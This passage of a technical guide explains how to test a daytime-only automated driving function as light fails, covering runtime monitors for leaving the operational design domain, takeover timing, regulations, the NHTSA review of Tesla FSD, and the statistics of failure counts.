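An average over frames can hide such dips. At 1.3 cycles a second, a camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 23 frames per cycle. If the score is 0.95 in 17 of them and 0.20 in the other six, the average is 0.75, well above a threshold of 0.5. But the detector misses the car for a fifth of a second in every cycle, and in that time a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers nearly three metres.

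The order of the misses also matters. If a faster strobe made the detector miss every third frame, it would still find the car in 67% of frames, but never in three consecutive ones, so the approaching vehicle would not brake under the rule used here. For each encounter, testers should record whether the detector satisfied the braking rule in time, its lowest score, and the longest run of missed frames.

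Some driving systems use a tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next and might bridge short gaps. The researchers added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, but none made up for the lost detections.

The type of lamp made a large difference. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN gave the car a score above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. A test report should name the colour and flash pattern, because "emergency lights" is too vague for others to reproduce the test.

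The researchers filmed a parked car as daylight faded. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in complete darkness. At a threshold of 0.5, it would still have detected the car, which was only five metres away. The study used publicly available detectors, not Tesla's, and the researchers caution that their findings may not explain the Tesla crashes into emergency vehicles that prompted the work.

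Darkness makes the lamps themselves easier to detect. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a system that detects the flashing light rather than the vehicle. Its detection rate was above 91% by day and above 99% at night. In tests with a stationary light, detection was almost perfect up to 20 or 30 metres by day and up to 40 or 50 metres at night. A team therefore needs a separate curve for each class of object, because the same drop in light can make a police car harder to detect while making its lamps easier to detect.

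## Test whether the system notices that it has left the domain

Several of the pass criteria set earlier depend on the monitor raising a flag. For example, if the detector weakens in the dark, the car passes only if the monitor raises its flag at least 62 metres before the pedestrian. Testers therefore have to run the monitor through the same bands of light as the detector. They also have to know what the monitor they are testing can detect, because engineers build monitors in very different ways.

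### Three ways to build a monitor

**A condition check compares a measured quantity with the ODD's limit.** For the daytime function, the software might read a light sensor ten times a second and raise the flag once the reading has stayed below 2,000 lx for three seconds. Without the wait, every bridge's shadow could raise the flag, but a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. The software can also calculate the sun's elevation from the clock and the car's position, and use a map to raise the flag before a tunnel begins. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, most such checks consist of predefined rules, which engineers can verify and certify. The rules cover only what somebody thought to measure, so a light sensor will not react to a dirty camera lens.

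**An OOD detector compares the current image with the training images.** One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from that list. Engineers train both parts together on familiar images until the copies closely match the originals. During driving, the software calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the copy and the original. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild only daytime roads should copy a lamplit street at night poorly, producing a large error. Testers should also try nearly black frames, which may produce a small error because they contain little for the decoder to get wrong.

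Another design measures distance in feature space. Before a neural network produces its output, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the features of the training images and calculate their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, S, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features x, the Mahalanobis distance is

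√((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single feature, the distance is the absolute difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation. If a feature averages 0.60 in daylight with a standard deviation of 0.05, an image with a value of 0.40 has a distance of 4. The software raises the flag when the distance exceeds a threshold.

**An error estimator predicts whether the detector's output is wrong.** The simplest version flags low confidence scores. Others run several detectors and measure how much they disagree, or look for implausible changes, such as a pedestrian who vanishes for two frames and then returns. Many of these methods can't flag a pedestrian the detector misses entirely, which is a problem in the dark. For example, each confidence score is attached to a box, so if the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, there is no score to check.

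Researchers draw the line between OOD detectors and error estimators in different places. The runway study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* classifies a method as an error estimator if it uses the model's internal features. It argues that unusual features can come from an unusual image or from the model's poor representation of an ordinary one. By that rule, a Mahalanobis distance computed from the detector's own features is an error estimator.

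### When the monitors should disagree

Even a perfect condition check, OOD detector and error estimator would give different answers about the same scene. The table shows the correct answers for the daytime function.

| Scene | Is it too dark for the ODD? | Is the image unfamiliar? | Is the output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit street at night, similar streets in the training data, every pedestrian found | Yes | No | No |
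| Unlit country road, no night scenes in the training data, pedestrian missed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same road with nobody on it, nothing reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low winter sun, absent from the training data, pedestrian found | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary street at noon, pedestrian behind a parked car missed | No | No | Yes |
| Camera out of focus at noon, pedestrian missed | No | Yes | Yes |

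If testers expected an error estimator to give a warning in every night scene, they would penalize it for giving none on a well-lit street where the detector had made no mistake. Each scene therefore needs three labels: the measured light, whether the training data contained similar scenes, and whether the detector's output was correct.

For the daylight limit, the condition check is the natural component to test against the pass criteria. The other monitors can catch problems that the limit does not describe, but the cause of their alarms may be unclear. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn, vibrating sensor mountings among the causes of a shift in the data, so a fault that was already present at noon could trigger an OOD detector's alarm at dusk.

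### What to measure

The share of departures flagged is the number of ODD exits that the monitor flags, divided by the number of exits in the test. Testers should count exits, not frames. Suppose a car drives for an hour at night and passes through ten tunnels by day, each for 20 seconds. A monitor that flags the whole night drive but none of the tunnels has flagged 95% of the dark frames, but only one of the eleven exits.

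False alarms inside the ODD are easiest to interpret as a number per hour of daytime driving. At ten frames a second, even a false-alarm rate of 1% of frames means 360 flagged frames an hour.

Delay is the time between the light crossing the limit and the monitor flagging the exit. Testers should report the longest delays as well as the median, and give a separate count of exits that the monitor never flagged. A one-minute delay matters less in civil twilight, when the light falls by about a sixth in that time, than in a tunnel, where a car entering at 50 km/h drives more than 800 metres.

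Three further measures connect the monitor's alarms with the detector's errors. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them by comparing the system with and without its monitor:

- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is what remains compared with a system whose perception makes no mistakes.
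- Availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

The runway study uses a simpler version that counts images. Suppose a detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 150 of those and 80 that the detector got right. The safety gain is 15%, the residual hazard 5% and the availability cost 8%. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the detector's original error rate, here 20%.

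The simple version treats all errors alike, although missing a pedestrian on the road is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement. The general definitions allow for that difference and for a negative safety gain, for example if needless alarms make the car brake hard in traffic.

The availability cost can be misleading for an out-of-ODD set. If the detector finds everyone on a lit street at night and the monitor flags the darkness, the formula records an availability cost, even though a daytime function is supposed to stop in the dark. Testers should therefore calculate the availability cost only from scenes inside the ODD.

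Guerin and colleagues also warn that the results apply only to one model in one domain. If engineers retrain the detector, they have to retest every monitor that uses its features or scores. Retraining doesn't affect a light sensor, but it may change the hazard that remains in the cases the sensor doesn't flag.

### Why deep night says little about dusk

Researchers often summarise an OOD detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image from outside the domain gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen image from inside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends heavily on which outside images the tester chooses.

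Suppose a hypothetical monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in each lighting condition, with an average of 10 by day, 12 at dusk and 30 in deep night. Its AUROC is practically 1 for separating day from deep night, but only 0.76 for separating day from dusk. If nine out of ten images in the outside set show deep night and the rest show dusk, the overall AUROC is still high, at 0.98. But if engineers set the threshold to flag 1% of daytime images, the monitor will flag only 9% of the dusk images.

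Older results on image classifiers show how much the choice of outside images can affect a monitor's measured performance. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested three monitors on images from other sources. One monitor used only the network's confidence in its most likely class. With a network called DenseNet-121, a threshold that caught 95% of random-noise images also rejected 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Catching 95% of the photographs from another collection meant rejecting 57% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

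Monitors also sometimes failed to detect images far from the training data. With the network VGG16, another monitor had an AUROC of only 0.06 on random noise. A value so far below 0.5 means that it usually rated the noise as more familiar than the real photographs. A monitor that works at dusk may therefore fail in complete darkness, so a team should report the monitor's results separately for each band of light.

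### Set the alarm threshold on other data

The team should choose a learned monitor's threshold on tuning images, not on the test set, and the same goes for the detector's threshold. The tuning images should include dusk scenes, because with daytime images alone the team can limit false alarms but cannot tell how many exits from the domain the monitor will miss.

The threshold also depends on the mix of tuning images. In SMIRK, the emergency-braking demonstrator, Borg and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor rejected roughly as many images as there were outliers in the tuning data. If 100 of 10,000 images are outliers, the monitor rejects 100 images, and each familiar image it rejects means that one outlier gets through. If 500 were outliers, the same rule would produce a stricter threshold, even though the road had not changed.

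Some published results come from thresholds that a car could not use, because engineers have to fix a car's threshold in advance. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tried 60 thresholds for each image, spread between the smallest and largest distance in that image. They note that this is infeasible during driving and shows the monitor's best-case performance.

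### SMIRK: a daytime function with a monitor for strange objects

Borg and colleagues wanted to keep SMIRK from missing pedestrians and from braking for anything else, which they call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden, needless stop. They therefore required SMIRK to reject input that does not resemble its training data, and built an autoencoder to do this.

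The monitor comes late in a chain of steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates that the car will hit it within four seconds.
2. The YOLO detector examines the latest camera image. If it finds no pedestrian, SMIRK does not brake.
3. If it finds one, the autoencoder examines the part of the image around the detected object.
4. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object. It keeps rejecting that object in later frames, whatever they show.
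5. If the error is lower, a set of rules checks the detection for plausibility, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. SMIRK then brakes.

The ODD requires clear daytime weather, an overhead sun, a rural road, headlights off, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The data rules require every image to show a road environment that matches the ODD, and even the unfamiliar objects must be of a type that could appear inside it. The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders crossing the road. Of these shapes, only cylinders appeared in the development data. The final verification used cubes and pyramids, so the monitor could not pass by recognising a shape from training.

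The table shows the number of errors when the object was within 80 metres.

| Data | Errors | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, 105,588 images | False detections | 444 | 13 |
| Internal test, 105,588 images | Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification, 158,066 images | False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification, 158,066 images | Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

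The monitor rejected every shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. It reduced SMIRK's rate of false detections per image from 0.21%, which exceeds the limit of 0.1%, to 0.015%. Most of the remaining false detections in the verification data were of distant children whose bounding boxes fitted poorly, and braking for them would have been correct.

SMIRK missed 2,762 more pedestrians, all within 50 metres. It still met its requirement, because it missed 3.2% of pedestrians at that range and the limit was 7%. The separate results for men, women and children show that 2,546 of the added misses, or 92%, involved the only adult man in the verification data, a construction worker. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may have looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder. Road workers belong to SMIRK's ODD, so these were false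 alarms inside the domain, which an average over all pedestrians hides.

In the simulator, the complete system braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian and never braked for a shape. It still hit two of the pedestrians, who started only 15 and 20 metres away.

None of these tests included darkness, and the design makes it hard to predict what would happen after sunset. The autoencoder runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. If the detector misses someone on a dark road, the autoencoder cannot flag the image. If the detector finds the person, the autoencoder may reject the detection because the pixels look unfamiliar, and SMIRK will then not brake. The autoencoder could therefore make the system less safe in the dark. SMIRK has only a radar and a camera, with no light sensor to enforce the daylight limit.

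An earlier version, which gave the autoencoder the whole image, came closer to monitoring the ODD and showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. Borg and colleagues abandoned it because it could not single out the shapes. The reconstruction error is an average over all pixels, so an object that fills 1% of the image with an error of 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the average. Giving the autoencoder only the area around the object solved that problem but discarded most of the scene. A system that has to detect both strange objects and darkness could use both versions, or add a light sensor.

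The monitor also struggled at close range, where the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians, probably because few training images showed people nearby. The researchers therefore switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

A team could extend the SMIRK tests by rendering the same pedestrian scenarios at dusk and at night. The team should record separately how often the detector misses the pedestrian and how often the monitor rejects a correct detection, because the two failures need different remedies.

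### Three monitors compared on runways

The runway study, published in 2026, tested a condition check, an OOD detector and an error estimator on the same images. Before training a model to detect the runway during a landing approach, the researchers checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the ODD. Only 7,868 of them, about 64%, were inside it. The researchers removed the rest, which showed the runway from positions or angles outside the permitted approach. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no information about lighting or weather, so the 64% reflects only the aircraft's position and attitude.

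The condition check compared position and attitude with the ODD's limits. The OOD detector measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flagged the image if any of these fell at the extremes of the training data. The error estimator compared values from inside the detector with those recorded for correct detections. The table gives the results as shares of 2,212 ordinary test images.

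| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Condition check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error estimator | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the detector's errors, but the detector's output was correct for roughly three out of four images they flagged. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* concludes that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

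Only the error estimator achieved a much larger safety gain than flagging the same number of images at random would have, 4.0% against 2.1%. The condition check flagged 20.5% of all images and achieved a gain of 4.6%, against 4.1% by chance. The OOD detector achieved 4.1%, against 3.9% by chance. The condition check may still have recognised departures from the ODD well, but being outside the permitted approach had little to do with whether the detector made a mistake.

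The researchers then degraded the images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels. These changes left the recorded position and attitude untouched, so the condition check could not detect them. The OOD detector often rejected nearly every image. At the middle level of defocus blur, it flagged all of them, including the 58% on which the detector it monitored was right. That may be the correct response to a condition outside the ODD. But the OOD detector missed most of the errors caused by the other kind of blur, which imitates frosted glass.

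The error estimator did worst when the detector made errors most often. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the estimator caught errors on only 4.7%. The noise probably disturbed the internal values that the estimator relied on. None of the five changes imitates night, so a team with a daytime function would have to repeat the comparison with real dusk and night images.

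### Results on driving data

In 2024, Henriksson and colleagues tested how well a monitor transfers from one driving dataset to another. They calculated a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel in the output of three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes. A large distance meant the model's output for that pixel was unusual for the predicted class. They discarded these pixels, hoping to remove more wrong classifications than right ones.

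On new Cityscapes images, the area under the curve was 0.88 to 0.89. On American images from BDD100K, it fell to between 0.54 and 0.73. As example requirements, the error (one minus the intersection over union) could be at most 15%, and the model had to keep at least half of the pixels. All three models met both requirements on Cityscapes. On BDD100K, even the best model had to discard more than 99% of the pixels to reduce the error to 15%.

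For one model, a stricter threshold increased the error on several datasets because the monitor was discarding correct pixels. The monitor was unreliable on the unfamiliar data it was supposed to guard against. Darkness can explain little of this, since the segmentation part of BDD100K contains few night images. The researchers point to differences in cameras, scenes and labelling.

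## Check that the vehicle responds in time

Suppose the daytime car enters an unlit tunnel at 50 km/h, and a person is standing in its lane 100 metres from the entrance. The detector never finds them. The monitor flags the darkness after two seconds, when the car has covered 28 metres and 72 remain. The flag is correct and meets the 62-metre requirement set earlier. If the car brakes immediately, it stops about 10 metres short of the person. If it asks the driver to take over and keeps its speed while it waits, it hits the person about five seconds later.

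A test on still images cannot distinguish these two cars, because it ends when the flag is raised. The car still has to warn the driver or slow down, and then reach a minimal risk condition, while relying on a detector that no longer meets its requirement.

Confirmation can fail even when the detector classifies most frames correctly. Suppose an OOD detector flags the dark stretches of a street but not the bright patch under each lamp. At 50 km/h, with lamps every 25 metres and a camera taking ten frames a second, the vehicle records 18 frames between one lamp and the next. If the detector flags 15 of them, it is right 83% of the time. But the longest unbroken run of flagged frames lasts only 1.5 seconds, so a rule that requires two continuous seconds never confirms the exit. A rule that requires 15 flagged frames out of the last 20 would confirm it.

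### The time budget

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. If the monitor needs 2 seconds to confirm darkness and the driver needs 10 to take over, the car drives about 167 metres outside its ODD. If the driver does not respond and the car then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 48 metres to stop.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' rules for automated lane keeping, also sets a 10-second period. The system issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over. If the driver does not, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre. This is the minimum time the car must allow, not a measurement of how quickly drivers respond. Drivers may need much less time if they were already watching the road, or longer if they were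 reading and have to make sense of a dark street.

The regulation also covers only roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A vehicle that keeps its speed for ten seconds there endangers few pedestrians. A developer who wants to use the same figure in a city needs a separate justification.

The next table shows how far the car drives outside its ODD under different responses. The car starts at 50 km/h in every row except the third.

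| Response | Driver takes over after 10 seconds | Driver does not respond, and the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps its speed while it waits | 167 m | 215 m |
| The car slows to 30 km/h at 1 m/s² while it waits | 127 m | 144 m |
| The car was already driving at 30 km/h | 100 m | 117 m |
| The car starts braking to a stop one second after confirming the exit | No takeover needed | 90 m |
| A map triggers the request 139 m before the limit | 0 m | 48 m |

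Slowing down while waiting shortens the distance and makes weak detection less dangerous, because the car needs only 17 metres to stop for a pedestrian from 30 km/h. Braking to a stop immediately is even better for the person in the tunnel, but it leaves a stationary car in a dark lane, where the next driver may hit it.

Pulling over avoids that, but the car must be able to detect traffic behind it. The United Nations regulation allows a lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre only if the change reduces the risk. If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that a fast one is approaching at the edge of its sensors' range. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the assumed speed is 130 km/h. The lane change should not force the other driver to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², or bring the two vehicles closer together than the distance the car travels in half a second.

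From these values, a car at 80 km/h that signals in good time needs a rear range of about 37 metres to move into a slower lane. At 50 km/h it needs about 74 metres, because traffic from behind approaches it faster. If darkness shortens the range of a rear camera, the car may have to stop in its own lane. Slowing down beforehand makes that more likely. Testers should therefore include traffic from behind in some of the runs.

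### Dusk and the tunnel entrance

In civil twilight, light halves about every four minutes, so it falls by only about 3% during the 12-second takeover. It falls even more slowly near a limit of 2,000 lx, which it reaches before sunset on a clear day. A detector that worked when the car crossed the limit will therefore almost certainly still work when the driver takes over. The main danger is that the monitor never confirms that the car has left the operational design domain, and the car keeps driving after dark.

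In a tunnel, the light can fall by a factor of a hundred within seconds, so the car spends nearly the whole takeover in the dark. But a car at 50 km/h leaves a short, 150-metre tunnel after about 11 seconds, just before the takeover is due. If the driver has not responded, the car may then brake to a stop in full daylight, back inside its ODD. Testers should check what happens to a pending request when the light returns, and what happens if a second tunnel follows immediately.

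Responding in time is much less of a problem when the vehicle has advance warning. The United Nations regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the end of a motorway journey, from unplanned ones, such as bad weather. A mapped tunnel is a planned event, and so is nightfall, since the car can calculate when the sun will set. A storm cloud that reduces the light below 2,000 lx is unplanned. At 50 km/h, if the car asks the driver to take over 187 metres before a tunnel, it has enough room to stop outside even if the driver never responds. Maps can be out of date, so testers should also delete the tunnel from the map and check that the light sensor detects the entrance.

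### Tests that add time and motion

The cheapest method is to replay a recorded drive at its original speed through the detector, the monitor and the software that chooses the response. Testers log when the light level crossed the limit, when the monitor confirmed it and when the car would have warned its driver. A dusk recording should begin well inside the ODD so that the test also reveals warnings that come too early.

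Replay cannot show whether the car would have avoided a collision, because the software's commands do not change the recording. If the software brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds, a real car would be 16 metres behind its recorded position, so every later frame shows the detector a view it would not have had.

In a closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a virtual car, and the simulator renders the next image from the new position. The complete SMIRK system was tested this way, but only in daylight. Testing an ODD exit requires changing the light during the run, either by lowering the sun or by sending the car into a tunnel.

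Track tests add the real camera, headlamps and brakes, and a volunteer at the wheel can show how long a takeover takes. Civil twilight allows about six five-minute runs in an evening, each in different light. In a covered hall or a closed tunnel, testers can repeat the same sudden darkness. Because track time is expensive, a team can use it mainly to repeat selected simulated runs, including those the vehicle passed by the smallest margin, and compare the stopping distances.

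### A locomotive judged by whether it stops

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon judged perception by whether the vehicle crashed or stopped safely. They tested a shunting locomotive in a virtual copy of a rail yard in Munich. To keep the number of tests manageable, they divided its ODD into small sections, which they call micro-ODDs, and started with one short route in clear weather between 10 am and 2 pm.

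A plain cube represented every possible obstacle. It came in six sizes, with edges from 0.5 metres (the smallest object the locomotive has to recognise) to 3 metres (roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon), in steps of half a metre. The researchers ran each of eight variations of the scenarios once with each size of cube and once without a cube, which made 56 runs.

KaITrain, the open-source driving software under test, received data from simulated lidar, camera and satellite positioning. It groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and stops for any cluster in the locomotive's path, without identifying the object. A model of the vehicle calculated the resulting speed, and the simulator moved the locomotive at that speed.

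KaITrain detected the smaller cubes consistently. Detection flickered as the edge length approached 2 metres, and with the default settings the software did not cluster larger cubes at all. A tester who tried only small cubes, assuming that large obstacles are easy to detect, would have missed this fault.

Other failures arose outside object detection. The digital map represented 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so it was inaccurate on curves, and the locomotive stopped for a cube beside its path. When there was no obstacle on the route, the locomotive drove past its destination because KaITrain has no function for stopping there. Scoring the lidar clusters frame by frame would have revealed neither problem.

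Schäfer and Cichon did not test darkness or an ODD exit, and their obstacle detection used lidar, which needs no daylight. A team could still apply the method to the daytime car by changing the light during each run. The team should record more than whether the car passes, because a car that stops 10 centimetres from a pedestrian passes just like one that stops 10 metres away. The smallest distance, the speed at any impact and the time of each step would show how close the car came to failing.

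### What vehicle rules require

The United Nations lane-keeping regulation requires a system to check its own detection range continuously and to limit its speed to what the sensors and conditions allow. If the system can no longer meet the requirements, the driver must not be able to activate it. While active, the system must also control the lights and wipers, so that a driver who takes over can see the road. Manufacturers demonstrate compliance through an audit of their safety approach, track tests and drives on public roads. A system may operate at night if its sensors reach far enough in the dark.

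The European Union has separate rules for fully automated vehicles. A draft by the European Commission (2021) listed minimum and maximum brightness among the operating limits to be described. The law that followed, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires the system to recognise the limits of its ODD and to respond when a condition no longer holds. A daytime-only shuttle would therefore have to respond to nightfall.

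A wider United Nations regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in late 2026. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the text on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must use credible test methods, such as simulation and track tests. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object by the end of January 2027.

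Some tests of automatic emergency braking already take place in the dark. The US rule, FMVSS 127, allows at most 0.2 lx of ambient light in its dark pedestrian tests, about as much as a full moon. Its daylight tests require at least 2,000 lx, which excludes dusk. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, also tests pedestrian braking at night, in some scenarios under street lamps. A car passes either programme's tests by braking for the dummy, whether or not it has recognised that it is dark. These tests require the car to brake at night, whereas a daytime-only function should have handed over or stopped by then.

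Emergency braking that works at night can still protect pedestrians during a takeover. But if it uses the same camera and detector as the automated function, both may miss the same person. Good test results also may not carry over to real streets. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe current rating tests as greatly simplified and report that systems do worse as clothing, lighting and surroundings become more realistic (*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*).

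They also examined crashes in which a car going straight hit a pedestrian crossing its path. The share that happened at night, dusk or dawn was 28% in a German database, 42% in Swedish insurance records and 57% among 79 fatal crashes in Sweden.

### The US investigation of late warnings

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is investigating late warnings from Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in conditions such as glare, fog and dust, not darkness itself. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency began the preliminary stage in October 2024 with four crashes, and the count has since risen to nine, one of them fatal.

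Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect degraded visibility. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driver had no timely warning when the system's perception failed.

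NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, covers much the same intervals as the time budget above. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view once it appears, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers at that point.

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and it requests any tests of how this affected drivers. It asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Tesla's claim that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", which may make drivers who believe it slower to take over.

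The agency has not established that a defect exists. Its documents describe an alleged defect and concerns raised by the available data. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the agency as still examining the system.

It is also unclear how much Tesla has already fixed. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though that does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

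The nine crashes do not show how often the system warns drivers too late. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is analysing six more incidents. It has also asked Tesla for the distance driven each month with FSD active, but that figure will not show how much of the distance was driven in glare, fog or dust, or how often the system warned the driver in time.

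## Work out how many cases are needed and what the counts show

Suppose a team has finished its near-boundary test of the daytime function, in light between 1,000 and 2,000 lx. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team recorded 300 encounters with pedestrians in the car's path, kept them out of training, and made sure no two shared a person, street or drive. The terms "miss" and "timely flag" have the same meanings as in the earlier pass criteria, with limits of 38 and 62 metres.

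The detector misses 45 pedestrians (15%), and the monitor flags 270 encounters (90%). In the 30 unflagged encounters, the detector misses six pedestrians. Only these six fail the pass criteria, because the other 39 misses come with a timely flag. The rate of unflagged misses is therefore 6 in 300, or 2%.

Multiplying the two separate rates (15% × 10% = 1.5%) gives the rate at which both fail only if the monitor is equally likely to fail whether or not the detector does. Here the monitor raised no flag in 6 of the 45 encounters with a miss (13%), but in 24 of the other 255 (9%).

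### Why the two components fail together

The team looks for a common cause and finds that in 100 encounters the car was driving towards a bright evening sky. The camera shortened its exposure, so a pedestrian in a dark coat blended into the road in the image. The monitor, which estimates the light level partly from the image, classified the scene as daylight.

| | Encounters | Missed | Unflagged | Missed and unflagged |
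|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even light | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Facing a bright sky | 100 | 25 (25%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| All | 300 | 45 (15%) | 30 (10%) | 6 (2%) |

Multiplying works in the first two rows, where 10% of 5% is 0.5% and 25% of 20% is 5%. It fails in the bottom row because the bright sky makes both components worse at the same time.

Some software engineers met this problem earlier, when they had several teams write the same program separately in the hope of making it more reliable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which such versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation, given in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), is that separate developers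 make similar mistakes because some parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it "illusory" to measure a driving system and its safety monitor separately and multiply the rates, because the share of hazards a monitor catches depends on which hazards the driving system creates. They tested a neural network that drove a simulated car, with a lidar-based monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They found that further training of the network could make the monitor less effective. A training step could even make the network safer by itself but the whole vehicle less safe.

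The same could happen to the daytime function. Suppose retraining cuts the misses from 45 to 30, but the monitor had already flagged the encounters with all 15 pedestrians that the function now detects. The monitor now flags 24 of 30 misses (80%) instead of 39 of 45 (87%), and six misses are still unflagged. A team that reused the old 87% would estimate about four unflagged misses and report an improvement that had not occurred.

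Dependence can also be slight. The runway study described earlier, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested its condition check and OOD detector as a pair. If the two had caught errors independently, 12.4% of the images would have had an unflagged error. The measured figure was 12.7%.

The invented count also gives only weak evidence of dependence. With 45 misses and 30 unflagged encounters, chance alone would produce six or more overlaps about 28% of the time. Counting the overlaps directly gives a valid estimate with or without dependence, so the team does not have to settle the question.

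The count must include results for the monitor that is supposed to recognise the ODD exit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) penalises a system for each perception error its monitor fails to flag, but assumes that a separate monitor for ODD exits already exists. The team's test of the daytime function includes that separate monitor.

Errors also overlap only if they concern the same person. If one detector misses the pedestrian on the left and another misses the one on the right, both have failed on the image, but together they have found everyone. Nagao and Machida (2026) therefore count shared errors object by object in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, which deals with systems that combine several detectors. In their example with three objects, both detectors find one, only one detector finds another, and neither finds the last.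 The pair's coverage is zero when counted by image and two thirds when counted by object.

### What 300 encounters can rule out

Six failures in 300 cases give an observed failure rate of 2%, but the true rate may be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, is 3.9%. If the true rate were 3.9%, six or fewer failures in 300 would occur only 5% of the time. If the developer's limit is 3%, the test has not shown that the function meets it, even though the observed rate is below the limit.

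A system with no failures in a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 encounters without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 encounters therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n encounters without a failure is about 3/n. The next table gives the number of encounters needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a given limit.

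| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

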